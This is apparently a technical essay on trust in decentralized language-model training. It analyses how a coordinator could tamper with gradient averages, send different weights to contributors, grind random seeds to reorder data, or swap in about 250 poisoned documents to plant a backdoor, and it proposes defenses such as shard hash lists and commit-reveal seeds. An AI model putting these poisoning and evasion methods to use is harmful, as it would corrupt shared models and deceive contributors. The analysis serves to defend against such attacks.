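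In practice, the standard algorithm cuts the update into as many pieces as there are nodes and starts each piece at a different node, which keeps all the connections busy. Each node is therefore the last to add to one piece. With fourteen nodes, a piece covers about 700 million of INTELLECT-1's 10 billion weights. A coordinator with a single node in the ring could set the average exactly for the piece that node adds to last. It could also shift all the other pieces, though without knowing what later nodes would add. A clumsy change would probably make the loss jump, and anyone could follow the run's progress on a public dashboard. A small change that barely affected how the model handled ordinary text would not show up there.

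Jaghouar and colleagues had each node round its numbers to 8 bits before sending them, and clip values more than six standard deviations from the mean. Each node works out the clipping range for itself, so a dishonest node could choose a wider one and send oversized updates. The rounding makes it harder to check the sums afterwards, because the software reordered the ring as connection speeds changed, and the same updates added in a different order round slightly differently. To reproduce an average exactly, an auditor would need every update and a log of the order.

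A node can also cheat on the second trip round the ring, when the nodes pass along the finished total. Suppose the third node correctly sends 12 to the first, but the first passes 15 to the second. The second node then gets an average of 5 while the others get 4. This time, comparing fingerprints would expose the problem, because the nodes no longer have the same weights.

Such a difference persists because every node subtracts the same average from its own copy of the weights in each round, so a copy that starts 0.1 too high stays 0.1 too high. As in Covenant-72B, new nodes are the most exposed. A node joining INTELLECT-1 copied the weights from one of the active nodes while the others paused, which took 30 to 60 minutes. If that active node sent an altered copy, the new node would keep the alteration from round to round. The alteration would reach the published model if the organisers happened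 to save the new node's copy.

Restarts carry the same risk as Covenant-72B's resynchronisations. When four of the twelve active nodes dropped out at the same time, the organisers resumed from a saved checkpoint. Only nodes that had kept their own copy of the checkpoint could have noticed if it had been altered.

The main protection against dishonest nodes was that Prime Intellect approved every contributor. This does nothing against the party that does the approving.

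### Covenant-72B: every contributor does the sum

In Covenant-72B, the updates 2, 4 and 6 would be in three separate files that all contributors can read. Each contributor downloads the files and adds the updates to get 12, so there is no running total to tamper with. To raise the average to 5, the coordinator would have to publicly add a fourth update of 8 to the list under a registered contributor's identity. Scaling would shrink an update much larger than the rest.

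This works even if contributors aren't suspicious, because their own machines do the addition in every round. But the coordinator distributes the program that does the addition, so contributors still have to trust or read that program.

INTELLECT-1 didn't work this way, probably because nodes would have had to download too much data. Each update took up about 10 gigabytes after rounding, so each of the fourteen nodes would have had to download 130 gigabytes per round to collect the others' updates. The ring required each node to send and receive less than 20.

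Contributors to Covenant-72B compress their updates heavily to save time, which also makes it practical for each of them to check the sum. They divide each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and send only the 64 largest from each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. What they leave out carries over to later rounds. Lidin and colleagues report that this makes the updates more than 146 times smaller, which cuts an update of 288 gigabytes to about 2. Twenty accepted updates therefore come to only about 40 gigabytes.

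### INTELLECT-2: one trusted cluster

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that anyone could join but in which outsiders did none of the merging. The run used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did. The team started from QwQ-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, and gave it 285,000 problems in mathematics and programming. In each round, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 256 problems, and a program marked every answer right or wrong. Training then made the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

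Writing the answers takes far more computation than learning from them, and the work is easy to divide because the machines don't need to exchange data with one another. Prime Intellect therefore gave it to outside contributors, called inference workers, who did about four and a half times as much computation as the trainers. The workers uploaded their answers, validators run by the company checked them, and the company's training cluster used the accepted ones to compute new weights. The cluster then sent the weights to relay servers, and the workers downloaded them from there for a later round.

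Outsiders supplied roughly four-fifths of the computation but never saw the weights being updated. They got only a new file of weights, with no sum to check.

| Run | Who computes the new weights | What a contributor sees | Who could notice a false result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Every node, from a total that has passed through all of them | Its own update, a neighbour's running total and the final average | No node alone; a node's two neighbours together could work out what it put in, but not whether it was honest |
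| Covenant-72B | Every contributor, from the separate updates | All the accepted updates | Every contributor, in the same round |
| INTELLECT-2 | The company's training cluster | Its own answers and the finished weights | People with access to the cluster |

### What the checksum proves

INTELLECT-2's workers did check the weights they received. The file was 62 gigabytes and arrived in pieces, on average within 14 minutes, so it could easily be damaged on the way. After reassembling it, each worker's software computed its SHA-256 checksum, a 64-character string that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes, and compared it with a checksum issued by the training cluster. If the two differed, the worker discarded the file and tried the next version.

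A matching checksum shows that the worker has the file the trainer described, but not how the trainer made it. If the trainer had planted a backdoor, it would have computed the checksum from the backdoored weights, and every worker would have found a match.

The check also gives limited protection against a compromised relay server. Workers received the checksum through the same relays as the weights, so an intruder who controlled a relay could have replaced both, unless the trainer had signed the checksum or workers could get it another way.

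The checksums are still worth keeping, because a worker can't easily store a 62-gigabyte file for every round but can store 64 characters. Two workers who kept their checksums could check whether they had received the same weights. If the organisers later published a checkpoint from the middle of the run, anyone with the old checksum could tell whether it was the file the workers had used.

### Strict checks on workers, none on the trainer

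The workers were strangers who might have been tempted to cheat, for instance by running a smaller and cheaper model. Prime Intellect's main defence was a method called TOPLOC. Every 32 tokens, the worker's software records a fingerprint of the numbers the model computes internally as it generates text, which slows the work by about 1%. A validator then runs the finished answer through the official model and compares the resulting numbers with the fingerprints. Processing a finished text is much faster than generating it, so the check can be up to a hundred times faster than the original work. It tolerates small differences between chips but reliably detects a compressed or altered model.

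Jaghouar and colleagues added other checks to the INTELLECT-2 run:

- Workers could not choose easy problems. A formula based on the worker's address, the round and its number of earlier submissions determined which problems it got, and the validator repeated the calculation.
- Workers could not cut answers short to save money. An answer had to reach the maximum length or end with a stop marker to which the model gave a probability above 10%.
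- Workers could not have a small model write the answer and use the large one only to produce the fingerprints. The validator looked at how likely the large model found each token, and a mismatch leaves a recognisable pattern.
- Reported scores had to fall within set limits.

Validators checked a random sample of the submissions, so workers could not predict which ones would be checked. If a submission failed, the protocol penalised and expelled the worker.

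None of these checks applied to the trainer, which could have changed the weights in several ways. It could have taught the model a chosen behaviour by adding its own answers to a batch and giving high marks to those that showed that behaviour. It could also have trained on other data between rounds, or overwritten part of the network directly, as the malicious server did in the image-classifier experiment described earlier.

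The trainer also had a legitimate reason to leave answers out. If all 16 answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them, so the trainer skipped such groups and kept collecting until it had a full batch. So a worker could not infer anything from the fact that its answers were never used.

Like Gauntlet's quick check on contributors' weights, TOPLOC would have helped a dishonest trainer. If a worker distrusted a new version of the model and kept using the previous one, its answers would fail the check, and the protocol would expel it.

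A worker that stored the weights themselves could still look for sudden changes, and this check is useful because the training steps in INTELLECT-2 were tiny. If the trainer used Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, the eight steps in a round would have moved a weight by at most about 0.0000024 at the run's learning rate. The workers' copies stored each weight in two bytes, so a weight of around 0.01 could change only in jumps of about 0.00006, some 25 times larger. In an honest round, at most about one in 25 weights of that size should therefore have looked different from the round before. A change to a whole section of the network at once would have stood out. This is a rough estimate, and a trainer could avoid detection by teaching the backdoor slowly, with the same small steps as the honest training.

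Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge some of this. They call the training cluster and the validators "trusted" throughout. In a passage on limitations, they write that the services that assign tasks and list available machines are centralized, and so are possible single points of failure. They add that the design brings in "trust assumptions that may not be suitable for more distributed or permissionless environments". They planned to replace both services with a network in which the machines find one another. That would have decentralized how workers are admitted and tasks assigned, but they do not propose in that passage to decentralize the computation of the weights, where a backdoor would most easily enter.

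### Different weights for different contributors

A coordinator that sends out finished weights can also send different versions to different people. Many federated systems protect privacy with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but none of the individual ones. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that a malicious server can use different versions of the weights to get around this protection without breaking the cryptography.

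Suppose three contributors would normally compute updates of 2, 4 and 6. The server can learn the second contributor's update by sending that contributor the real weights and sending the other two a version with some layers disabled. No training signal passes through the disabled layers, so the other two updates are zero. The sum is 0 + 4 + 0, which is the second contributor's update. This works just as well with a million contributors.

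The two contributors with disabled weights could easily notice the attack, because honest training almost never produces an update of all zeros, though the victim could not, since its weights are the real ones. Pasquini and colleagues built a version that is harder to notice because it affects only two numbers in the network, about 0.0007% of the total. The server adjusts the victim's copy so that these two numbers produce a training signal only if a particular picture is in the victim's data. It then uses the sum to infer whether the picture was there. On small image classifiers, the inference was right about 99% of the time when the victim trained on up to 128 pictures at once. Zeros are common in ordinary updates, so the other contributors would have little reason to suspect two more.

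Privacy matters less in an open run whose training data is public, but a coordinator may have other reasons to send out different weights. In INTELLECT-2, it could have used them to get rid of a particular worker. The trainer would send that worker altered weights with a matching checksum. The worker's check would pass, but its answers would fail TOPLOC because the validator would be using the official weights. To everyone else, the worker would appear to have cheated. To defend itself, the worker would need to have kept the checksum and proof that it came from the trainer.

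### Comparing fingerprints

As a remedy, Pasquini and colleagues propose that each contributor send a hash of the weights it received to all the others and stop if any of the hashes differ. But contributors in federated learning usually communicate only through the server, which could replace each hash with the one the recipient expects. Contributors therefore have to sign their hashes, and they need to get one another's public keys beforehand from a source other than the server. The comparison also adds a round of messages, which is inconvenient when the contributors are phones that may go offline at any moment.

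Pasquini and colleagues also describe a way to build the comparison into secure aggregation itself. In the usual method, each pair of contributors shares a secret number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two contributors hold 2 and 4 and their secret number is 10, they send 12 and −6. The server can compute the sum, 6, but not either update. In the modified version, each contributor computes the secret number partly from the weights it received. If the weights differ, the secret numbers no longer match, and the server gets a meaningless sum. For example, if one contributor used 10 and the other 17, they would send 12 and −13, and the server would get −1. The change adds no extra messages.

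It is in some ways easier for workers to compare checksums in a decentralized run than in a federated one. Contributors to INTELLECT-2 already had cryptographic addresses for signing, and the run kept a public ledger of who had joined. Each worker could have posted its 64-character checksum there after every download. Workers could then have compared checksums without learning one another's internet addresses, which the run kept hidden to prevent attacks. Prime Intellect had decided against letting workers pass the weights among themselves for the same reason.

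To compare checksums, INTELLECT-2's workers would have to record which step each one belonged to. They wrote answers with weights that were at least two steps old, and a worker with a slow connection could legitimately have an older version than its neighbour. Pasquini and colleagues consider the problem much harder in asynchronous systems that deliberately combine updates made from different versions of the model, and they leave an efficient solution open.

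Comparing fingerprints shows only that everyone has the same weights. Pasquini and colleagues point out that the server can still send the same malicious weights to everybody. They also note that letting contributors verify the sum of the updates is meaningless if the server alone turns that sum into new weights. INTELLECT-2's trainer did this step alone, so a proof would have had to cover the whole training step, not just the addition, to be useful. In the ring example, all three nodes would find that their fingerprints matched and continue with an average of 5.

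### After the contributors have left

A coordinator could avoid these risks by waiting until the shared run was over. INTELLECT-1's contributors produced a base model, which continues text but follows instructions poorly. Prime Intellect then did the remaining work itself, using tools from Arcee AI. It ran 16 rounds of fine-tuning on example conversations and other material, then 8 more to train the model to prefer better answers to worse ones. Finally, it made 16 merges, which combined the weights of separately tuned versions. The contributors had taken part in averaging their updates during the shared run, but the organisers chose these merges on their own.

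This stage changed the model a great deal, raising its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 8.1% to 38.6% and its score on the knowledge test MMLU from 37.5% to 49.9%. Prime Intellect published the model from before and after the stage, along with the data for each stage, so an outside auditor can compare the two versions. But the auditor would expect large differences between them, so finding some would not prove tampering.

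Most of the training behind INTELLECT-2 happened before its contributors joined. The run started from QwQ-32B, which already scored 76.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and two weeks of experiments by the community and Prime Intellect raised this to 78.8%. Any backdoor in QwQ-32B would have been there from the start, and the contributors had no way of knowing about it.

Prime Intellect trained its next model without outside contributors. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3* announced a model with 106 billion weights, built from an existing open model, GLM-4.5-Air. Both stages of training ran on a single cluster of 512 Nvidia H200 chips over two months. Sacra's *prime intellect*, a profile of the company, dates the release to November 2025. Prime Intellect published the weights, the training software and the practice tasks, which outside auditors can examine, but the run had no independent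 contributors who could have kept records of it.

Prime Intellect now mainly sells computing power and training services. According to Sacra, its managed training service, Lab, became generally available in May 2026, and the company's *Leveraging NVIDIA to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack* (2026) mentions thousands of hosted training runs. Palazzolo's news report, *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference*, classes it as a "neocloud", a company that rents out AI chips. *Prime Intellect*, a page by Nebius, one of its cloud suppliers, describes models writing answers on many separate clusters, which the company then gathers for centralized training. This keeps INTELLECT-2's division of labour but replaces the volunteers with rented clusters. The company holds nearly all the coordinator's powers over its hosted service, and customers have to trust it much as they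 would any cloud provider.

Covenant-72B was the most open of these runs while the shared training was under way, but its organisers also did the final stage privately. They fine-tuned the model offline on 14.8 billion tokens of conversations, code, mathematics and other material. This was little more than 1% of the 1.1 trillion tokens in the shared run, but it produced Covenant-72B-Chat, the version designed for conversation. The fine-tuning took 57,000 steps in two stages, the first on texts of up to 4,096 tokens and the second on texts of up to 8,192. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the chat model scored 64.7%, against 40.7% for the chat version of LLaMA-2-70B.

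During these steps, contributors had no updates to download and no average to compute. If somebody had put a backdoor into the conversations, nobody could have found it in Gauntlet's public list or a complete archive of the shared run. But the organisers published the model from before the fine-tuning. A contributor that kept the last shared weights can check that this file is the model everyone trained, and a user who distrusts the chat version can redo the fine-tuning from it.

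## Choosing the data and its order: Psyche and the data-ordering experiments

A coordinator that chooses the training text can influence a run without altering the updates or their average, because every update reflects the text the contributor trained on. Contributors to Covenant-72B could recompute every average correctly and still not know whether their data shards contained what the organisers had described.

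### How Psyche hands out data

Nous Research, a company that publishes open language models, built Psyche, a system for training models over the internet, and describes its design in *Democratizing AI*. Psyche's coordinator, a program on the public blockchain Solana, stores the list of participants, moves the run from one phase to the next and issues random numbers. Contributors exchange heavily compressed results after every training step, whereas those in Covenant-72B trained alone for 30 steps between exchanges.

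At the start of a training phase, the program issues a random seed, a number that a fixed formula turns into a random-looking choice. The same seed always produces the same choice, so contributors can work out which data to train on. They fetch it from a "data provider", which can be a server or their own local copy of the dataset. Then they train and send one another their results.

The program's random numbers also select some contributors as witnesses, who then use Bloom filters to record whose results they have received. A Bloom filter starts as a row of zeros. To add a result, a witness runs it through several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and changes those positions to 1. Suppose result A sets positions 2 and 7, and result B sets positions 4 and 9. If result C maps to positions 3 and 9, it can't have arrived, because position 3 is still 0. If C maps to positions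 2 and 9, the filter reports it as present even if it never arrived. Nous Research accepts occasional errors like this because the filters use few resources. The witnesses send their filters to the coordinator program, and the run stops to regroup if too few of them do.

The filters confirm that contributors shared their results, but not that they trained on the assigned data or that the data provider sent the right text. *Democratizing AI* describes witnesses as verifying "liveness and correctness", but says that a practical way to verify the training itself is still an open problem. Nous Research was trying out an approach in which contributors duplicate one another's work and compare the results. This could catch a contributor that cheats but not a dishonest data server, because two honest contributors who received the same altered text would produce similar results and pass the comparison.

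### Who chooses the dataset

The Solana program follows a run's settings, but a person has to choose them first. *Democratizing AI* does not name who may set the data source or change a run's settings, and neither does Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche*, which announced a later series of runs. Both show that Nous Research chose the data. For Consilience, Psyche's first large model, which has 40 billion weights, the company planned to use 20 trillion tokens. It took 14 trillion from FineWeb, a public web collection, and 4 trillion from a multilingual companion, after removing some less common languages. It also took 0.2 trillion tokens of computer code, repeated to reach 1 trillion. For the later runs, it was mixing at least six public collections and testing which mixture worked best.

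These are ordinary decisions for a developer, but an attacker would also leave out some text and repeat other text. Contributors can't tell from their own data why the developer made a choice.

*The Next Phase of Psyche* describes the runs as coordinated by Psyche's programs on Solana "with no human intermediary". That may be true of the schedule, but not of the dataset. A person may also control the program itself, since the holder of a Solana program's upgrade key can replace the program, unless the key has been given up. Nous Research began with a test network for approved participants, and Lidin and colleagues still listed Consilience as a run for approved contributors in March 2026.

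Psyche's two kinds of data provider carry different risks. Contributors who keep a local copy of a public dataset can download it from its original publisher, so a dishonest coordinator cannot easily change the text. If contributors instead fetch the data from a server during the run, whoever controls the server can send them any text, including different text to different contributors. An intruder could control the server without controlling anything else in the run.

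### Who would read Covenant-72B's shards?

In Covenant-72B, the organisers converted all the text to tokens in advance and stored the tokens in shards on object storage, a rented online file store. Contributors downloaded their next shards in the background while they trained. Lidin and colleagues explain that converting text during training would have slowed contributors down, and that everyone had to agree on what each shard contained so that the validator could test updates against it.

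A shard therefore reached contributors as a long list of numbers. Anyone could turn the numbers back into text, because the run used the public tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3 model, but there was too much text for contributors to read. One contributor's 11.8 million tokens for a single twenty-minute round come to roughly 9 million words, which would take 25 days to read nonstop at 250 words a minute.

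A contributor could instead use a program to decode a shard and search for its passages in DCLM, the public collection of web pages that supplied nearly all the text. This is harder for the end of the run, when the organisers switched to 14.2 billion tokens of higher-quality material. About a quarter of that was web text like the main phase's, and the rest was a blend of instructions, synthetic web pages, code and mathematics. An auditor would need the exact recipe to rebuild the blend.

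A contributor that found a suspicious shard would have gained little by refusing it. If it had trained on clean text from elsewhere, Gauntlet's loss tests would have made it look like a copier, and it would eventually have lost its place in the average. Its best option would have been to show the shard to others. Lidin and colleagues mention that assignments could overlap, so contributors assigned the same shard could also have compared fingerprints to check that they had received the same file.

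### Why the order matters

Even if every shard is genuine, a coordinator can influence training by choosing the order in which contributors train on the text. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2021) showed that an attacker could damage a model, or plant a backdoor in it, using only clean data.

Training uses one small batch of data at a time, and the update from each batch differs slightly from the update the whole dataset would give. If the batches come in random order, these sampling errors point in different directions and mostly cancel. An attacker who chooses the order can make the errors point the same way for a while.

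Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway towards the value that suits the current example. That value is 4 for one example and −4 for another. If the example with value 4 comes first, the weight goes to 2 and then to −1. In the opposite order, it ends at 1.

Shumailov and colleagues use a known formula to show where this difference comes from. For N batches and a learning rate η, the weights after one pass are

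θ_end = θ_start − η × Σⱼ gⱼ + η² × Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ<ⱼ₎ Hⱼgₖ + smaller terms

where gⱼ is the gradient of batch j at the starting weights and Hⱼ describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The single sum is the same in any order. The double sum pairs each batch with the batches before it, so it changes with the order. In the example, the gradients at the starting weight are −4 and 4, which add up to 0, and H is 1. If the 4 comes first, the double sum contributes 0.5² × 1 × (−4) = −1, which is exactly where the weight ended.

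The error grows when similar examples are grouped together. With the targets 4, −4, 4 and −4, the weight ends at −1.25. With 4, 4, −4 and −4, it ends at −2.25, although both orders use the same four examples once each.

In a simplified analysis with one weight and normally distributed gradients, the researchers worked out when sorting the batches is certain to enlarge the double sum:

σ/μ ≥ √π × (M/m − 1)

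Here μ is the average gradient, σ is how widely the batches' gradients spread around it, and m and M are the smallest and largest values of H. If M is 50% larger than m, the spread has to be at least 0.89 times the average. Large batches make this condition harder to meet, because averaging over more examples reduces the spread.

### Slowing and resetting a model

The attacker in these experiments sat between the stored data and the model. It trained a smaller "surrogate" model on the same batches and used the surrogate's loss on each example to estimate which examples would be hard (high-loss) for the real model, so it did not need access to the real model. During the first epoch (one pass through the dataset), it only recorded the data. It then sorted the data by loss, from easy to hard, from hard to easy, or in one of two patterns that alternate between easy and hard examples.

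Shumailov and colleagues tested this on two datasets of small images, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred), and on AGNews, a set of news articles labeled by topic. They compared reordering intact batches with reshuffling, which moves individual examples between batches. The ranges below cover the four sorting patterns.

| Dataset and model | Random order | Intact batches in a chosen order | Examples reshuffled between batches |
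|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AGNews, small text classifier | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

These are the attacked models' best scores on test data. For reshuffling, the best score came in the first epoch, before the attack started. On the image data, the models did no better than guessing in almost every later epoch. The AGNews results are much less reliable, since accuracy on that language task had a reported standard deviation of up to 15%.

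A single epoch of attack did lasting harm. One experiment attacked a ResNet-18 only at epoch 10 and used random order for the rest of training. Sorting intact batches from low to high loss lowered accuracy at epoch 100 by about 3%. The most damaging version filled each batch with images of a single class, and the model had not fully recovered more than 90 epochs later.

Rearranging whole batches did much less harm when the system drew new batches at random before each epoch, lowering accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points on any of the three datasets. But an attacker who reshuffled individual examples still ruined the image classifiers. Drawing new batches therefore helps only if the attacker can't rearrange the data afterwards.

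### Planting a backdoor with clean pictures

Shumailov and colleagues planted a backdoor by exploiting the fact that a batch affects the model only through its gradient. The attacker first computes the gradient that pictures with a trigger and a false label would produce, then looks for ordinary, correctly labeled pictures whose gradient is as close to that as possible. If the false pictures would move two weights by 3 and −1, for example, ordinary pictures that move them by 2.8 and −0.9 would teach the model nearly the same thing. In their experiments, trying 300 random selections and keeping the closest worked well enough.

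The test used a VGG16 image classifier that had first trained normally on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs. The trigger was a flag-like pattern over the image. An attacker with access to the model got an average of 91% of images with the trigger classified as it wanted, compared with 11% without an attack and 99.7% when the attacker openly added false images. Accuracy on normal images was 78.5%, compared with 79.6% without an attack, so ordinary tests would hardly have shown a difference. Most models learned the trigger after three to five of the chosen batches.

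The attack's success rate fell to between 49% and 68%, depending on batch size, when the attacker had only a surrogate model. A trigger of nine white lines succeeded at most 34% of the time, even when the attacker had access to the model. The triggers covered 30% of the picture, which made them conspicuous.

This attack needs control over exactly which examples go into a batch, and it repeats some examples and leaves others out. A contributor who keeps records could notice the repetition. An attack that only changes the order uses every example once, so it creates no repetition to notice.

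### Would it work on a large language model?

A coordinator would have some advantages over the attacker in these experiments. It has the official weights, so it doesn't need a surrogate model, and it has the whole dataset before training begins, so it doesn't have to spend an epoch recording it. It could also give many contributors the same kind of text at the same time, so averaging their updates would not cancel their shared error. If every contributor trained on legal documents in one round and on chat forums in the next, the model would shift toward one and then the other.

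The other differences make the attack harder. The double sum grows with the square of the learning rate, and Shumailov and colleagues found that their attacks needed a sufficiently high one. They report using 0.1 with the Adam optimiser for the CIFAR-10 models, whereas Covenant-72B used a variant of Adam with a peak learning rate of 0.00012, about 800 times lower. Each Covenant-72B contributor also processed some 393,000 tokens per step, against batches of 32 to 128 pictures in the experiments, which reduces the spread between batches. The attacker in the backdoor experiment had to match a gradient in a small network, and matching one across 72 billion weights by picking from ordinary text would be far harder. Shumailov and colleagues argue that larger datasets help the attacker by offering more examples to choose from, but they also call exact matching intractable and say its difficulty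 grows with the size of the batch and the dataset.

The language experiments don't settle the question. Reordering intact batches did no clear harm on AGNews, but that is a text classification task for a small network. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) provides more relevant evidence. Its experiments varied the position of harmful examples in the data used to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion weights. The attack worked best when these examples were spread evenly through training. Examples at the beginning were mostly ineffective because later clean training erased their effect. Examples at the end worked about as well as evenly spread ones if there were enough of them, such as around 100, and fewer were needed when less clean data came before them.

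Those examples were poisoned, so the result does not show that clean text in a chosen order can plant a backdoor in a language model. It does suggest that choosing the order would help a coordinator that also swaps in poisoned data. The coordinator could spread the poisoned text through the run or save it for the end, when little honest training remains to weaken its effect.

An unusual data order is weak evidence of abuse, because honest developers also choose the order and sometimes make mistakes. Covenant-72B's organisers saved their best data for the end, as many laboratories do. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) reports a search of public code that found 290 files, 2.6% of those examined, in which programmers formed the batches first and then shuffled the batches. The same examples then stay together, which is usually not what the programmer wanted. The study also tested audits that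 look for privacy leaks in training, and they could detect this order of operations only when the auditor had the most power the study considered. An outside auditor with only a finished language model would have little chance of working out how the data was shuffled.

As with tampering in INTELLECT-1's ring, crude sabotage would show up in the loss, but arranging the data to slightly favour one kind of text would not.

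### A published list of shard fingerprints

A coordinator can rule out most swaps by publishing the hash of every shard before the run begins. Contributors' software can then check each shard against the list, much as INTELLECT-2's workers checked their weights. If the coordinator replaces a shard or sends one contributor a different version, its hash won't match the published one.

The list would be small. If the organisers of Covenant-72B had cut the 1.09 trillion tokens of the main phase into shards of 100 million, the list would have held 10,900 hashes of 64 characters each, about 700 kilobytes in total. They could have put a single hash of the whole list on the blockchain, so that nobody could alter the list later.

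The list fixes which data the run uses but doesn't show that the data is good, because a shard that was bad when the organisers hashed it will still match its hash. Organisers should therefore also publish how they made each shard, including the source pages, the tokenizer and any filters. An outside auditor could then rebuild some shards from the public source and check that the hashes agree.

An auditor who rebuilt 300 randomly chosen shards out of 10,900 would have about a 95% chance of finding a problem if 1% of the shards were bad, but less than a 3% chance if only one were. This is a serious weakness because a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough for a backdoor and would easily fit in one shard. Reliably catching a single bad shard requires rebuilding all of them, which takes a lot of computing but far less than training, and several auditors could share the work.

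### Seeds nobody can choose

The list doesn't fix the order of the data. For that, Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers show where the randomness they use to select data comes from. In the simplest version, the coordinator publishes a seed and a public formula turns it into an order, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

A dishonest coordinator can defeat this by trying seeds in private. Suppose there are four shards, A, B, C and D, and it wants the model to see D last:

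| Seed | Order the formula gives | Does it suit the coordinator? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, A, D, B | No |
| 2 | D, B, A, C | No |
| 3 | B, C, A, D | Yes |

The coordinator announces that the seed is 3. Everyone checks the formula, finds that 3 does give B, C, A, D, and accepts the order. Publishing a commitment to the seed before the run doesn't help either, because the coordinator can search for a suitable seed before committing to one.

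Searching for a suitable seed takes little compute, even at a realistic scale. Suppose the formula hashes the seed together with each shard's number and sorts the shards by the results. Suppose also that the coordinator wants five particular shards out of 10,900 to fall in the last 1% of training. About one random seed in 10 billion would achieve this, and a modern graphics card can test that many in under a minute.

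If the protocol draws a new seed whenever a round restarts, a coordinator could also cancel rounds whose seeds it disliked and blame lost connections.

Several parties can instead create the seed together. Each picks a secret number and publishes a commitment to it. Once all the commitments are in, everyone reveals their numbers, and a formula combines them into the seed. Suppose the seed is the last digit of the sum, and the coordinator picks 7, Ana picks 2 and Ben picks 5. The sum is 14, so the seed is 4. The coordinator can't search beforehand for a number that gives a seed it likes, because it doesn't know what Ana and Ben have committed to.

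The coordinator can still cheat a little by revealing its number last. Once Ana and Ben have revealed 2 and 5, it can choose between a seed of 4, by revealing its own number, and a seed of 7, by pretending to have lost its connection. If it secretly controls five contributors who all reveal last, it can choose among 32 seeds. Nearly half the time, that is enough to get a favorable order that would otherwise come up only once in 50 draws. The missing numbers would be public, so a contributor who kept records could notice if the same identities kept failing to reveal.

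The blockchain Tezos faces the same problem when it randomly selects who takes part in running the network. Tezos' *Randomness generation* describes a protocol that combines this commit-and-reveal method with verifiable delay functions, which are calculations that take a long time however many machines work on them, but whose results are quick to check. If the seed is the output of a calculation that takes an hour, and participants must reveal their numbers within ten minutes, nobody can learn which choice would suit them in time to act on it. *Democratizing AI* doesn't explain where Psyche's random numbers come from, which matters more than in most systems because the same numbers assign the data and pick the witnesses.

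The organisers should publish the list of shard fingerprints before anyone can know the seed. Otherwise, the coordinator could work out which shard will come last and put its chosen text there. The organisers should also close the list of contributors before the seed can be known. In INTELLECT-2, a formula based partly on a worker's address determined which problems the worker received, so somebody who could register freely might have generated addresses until one received the problems they wanted.

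Even if the data order is fair, a coordinator that also scores updates could refuse those from contributors assigned data it wants to exclude. If the assignments are public, a contributor who keeps records can count the refusals for each type of text. The Covenant-72B run left out about three in ten updates. At that rate, about 30 of 100 updates trained on Spanish shards would be refused, give or take 5, and 60 refusals would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

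## Swapping in poisoned data: how few documents it takes

A coordinator that controls the data can also replace some of the genuine text with documents written to plant a backdoor. In October 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the success of such an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. About 250 were enough at every model size they tried. Researchers used to measure these attacks by share, which made large models look fairly safe because even a small share of a trillion tokens is a huge amount of text.

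### The 250-document experiment

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight. The largest was therefore trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

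Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. A model that learned to associate the trigger with random tokens would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers had the models continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. A rise of 50 meant the text had visibly broken down.

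With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. According to the researchers, larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the dilution from seeing more clean text.

The same pattern held for a different behaviour, a switch from English to German. The researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from the halfway point of its training, with between 0.1% and 5% of the examples poisoned. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of them into the same batch was less efficient, possibly because a model needs some poison in each of several successive training steps.

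The experiments used what Anthropic calls "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors", in this case producing gibberish. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, the long main stage of training on general text, without fine-tuning the model. They leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. They also did not test whether backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that commercial chatbots go through, though in their own smaller test, the pretraining backdoors did not survive fine-tuning.

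### One assignment in Covenant-72B

In each round of Covenant-72B, a contributor trained for 30 steps on 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens each:

192 × 2,048 × 30 = 11,796,480 tokens

The study's 250 poisoned documents, 420,000 tokens in total, would fill about 3.6% of one contributor's assignment for a single round. Spread evenly, that would be about eight documents per step. The whole run used 1.1 trillion tokens, or about 93,000 assignments of this size, and the coordinator would have had to alter only one of them.

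Poisoning one contributor's data would probably not have been enough. In the study, every poisoned document acted directly on the only copy of the model. In Covenant-72B, the poisoned contributor's update would have been averaged with about 16 others from contributors who trained on clean text. Compression would also have held back all but the largest changes, at least until later rounds. The coordinator could compensate by sending poisoned documents to all 17 contributors. If each received the study's full dose, the total would be about 7 million tokens, less than a thousandth of one percent of the run. The study did not cover training in which separate copies of the model learn alone and then merge, so the dose needed there is unknown.

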